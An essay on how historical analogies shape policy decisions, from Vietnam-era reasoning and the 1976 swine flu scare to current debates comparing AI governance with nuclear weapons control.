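Historical comparisons have misled governments before. In *Analogies at War* (1992), Yuen Foong Khong studied how American officials decided to fight in Vietnam in 1965. Many of them drew on the Korean War, from which they took the lesson that American troops could stop a communist advance, but that attacking the north too hard would bring in China. Khong argues that this explains why President Johnson chose gradual bombing and ground troops over withdrawal or a harsher attack. George Ball, a senior State Department official, persuaded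 almost nobody when he objected that South Vietnam was politically much weaker than South Korea had been, and compared the American position with France's before its defeat in Vietnam in 1954.

Some scholars think leaders choose analogies to justify decisions they have already made. Khong replies that officials also used analogies in private, where there was no public to convince. Drawing on psychology, he explains that they used them badly because people tend to pick a past event for its surface resemblance and then stick with it despite contrary evidence.

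In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May advised officials to separate what they know about the present from what is unclear and what they presume before acting on an analogy. Officials should then list how the past case is like the present one and how it differs. One of their examples is the swine flu scare of 1976, when American officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a virus that never spread widely. A list would have shown early on that the likeness to 1918 was largely a presumption.

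Klyman and Piliero's article lists ten similarities between AI and nuclear weapons and ten differences. The equal totals don't show how well the analogy holds, because the items are not equally important. For a non-proliferation treaty, it matters far more that developers often make AI openly available than that AI can resemble human intelligence. The list is useful only when used to work out which differences would make a particular policy fail.

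Listing differences does not guarantee good judgement either. In a June 1965 memorandum, President Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, concluded that the French and American positions in Vietnam were not fundamentally alike, partly because the war had divided France while most Americans supported their government. Within a few years, the war had divided Americans too.

Experiments show that comparisons can sway people. In 1981 the psychologist Thomas Gilovich described an imaginary crisis to students, with details that recalled either the Second World War or Vietnam. Those who read the Second World War version favoured stronger intervention, although the details had no bearing on the decision. *Historical Analogies and Public Support for Foreign Policy Action* (2026) finds that leaders' use of analogies to win public support has limits. Comparing AI with uranium probably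 makes people more willing to accept strict controls, but there seems to be no published experiment that measures the effect. Such an experiment would compare AI with uranium for some people and with oil for others, then ask which policies they want.

Hatz offers a more favourable view of the nuclear analogy. In her review of 43 studies, she found that scholars often use it in ways that do not require AI and nuclear technology to be closely alike:

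- Concepts: nuclear strategy provides a precise language for rivalry, which researchers can adapt. Stafford and colleagues combined ideas from arms races and patent races, and found that investment in safety could increase risk by encouraging developers to release less mature systems sooner.
- Warnings: a failed policy, or a successful one that would not work for AI, can still teach something. The Baruch Plan is a warning against proposals that lock in one country's lead.
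- Imagination: governments seriously discussed international ownership of the atom in 1946, so similar ideas for AI deserve a hearing.

The warnings are the most useful of these because people can check them against the particular ways AI differs. Imagination is riskier because a famous precedent can make a proposal seem respectable even if the precedent failed. Hatz's method also favours the analogy. She left out works that don't engage closely with a nuclear case or that make no recommendations for AI, which probably excluded some of the analogy's critics. Her review is good evidence of how researchers use nuclear history, but it does not test whether their recommendations would work.

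It also matters which nuclear danger AI is compared to. *Today’s AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, compares AI with nuclear winter, the slow and uncertain disruption of climate and food supplies after a nuclear war. It warns that treating AI like a sudden nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the arms race's worst dangers. Someone using the nuclear winter comparison would watch for gradual damage to several systems at once, such as elections and public trust, which an inspector counting chips would not detect.
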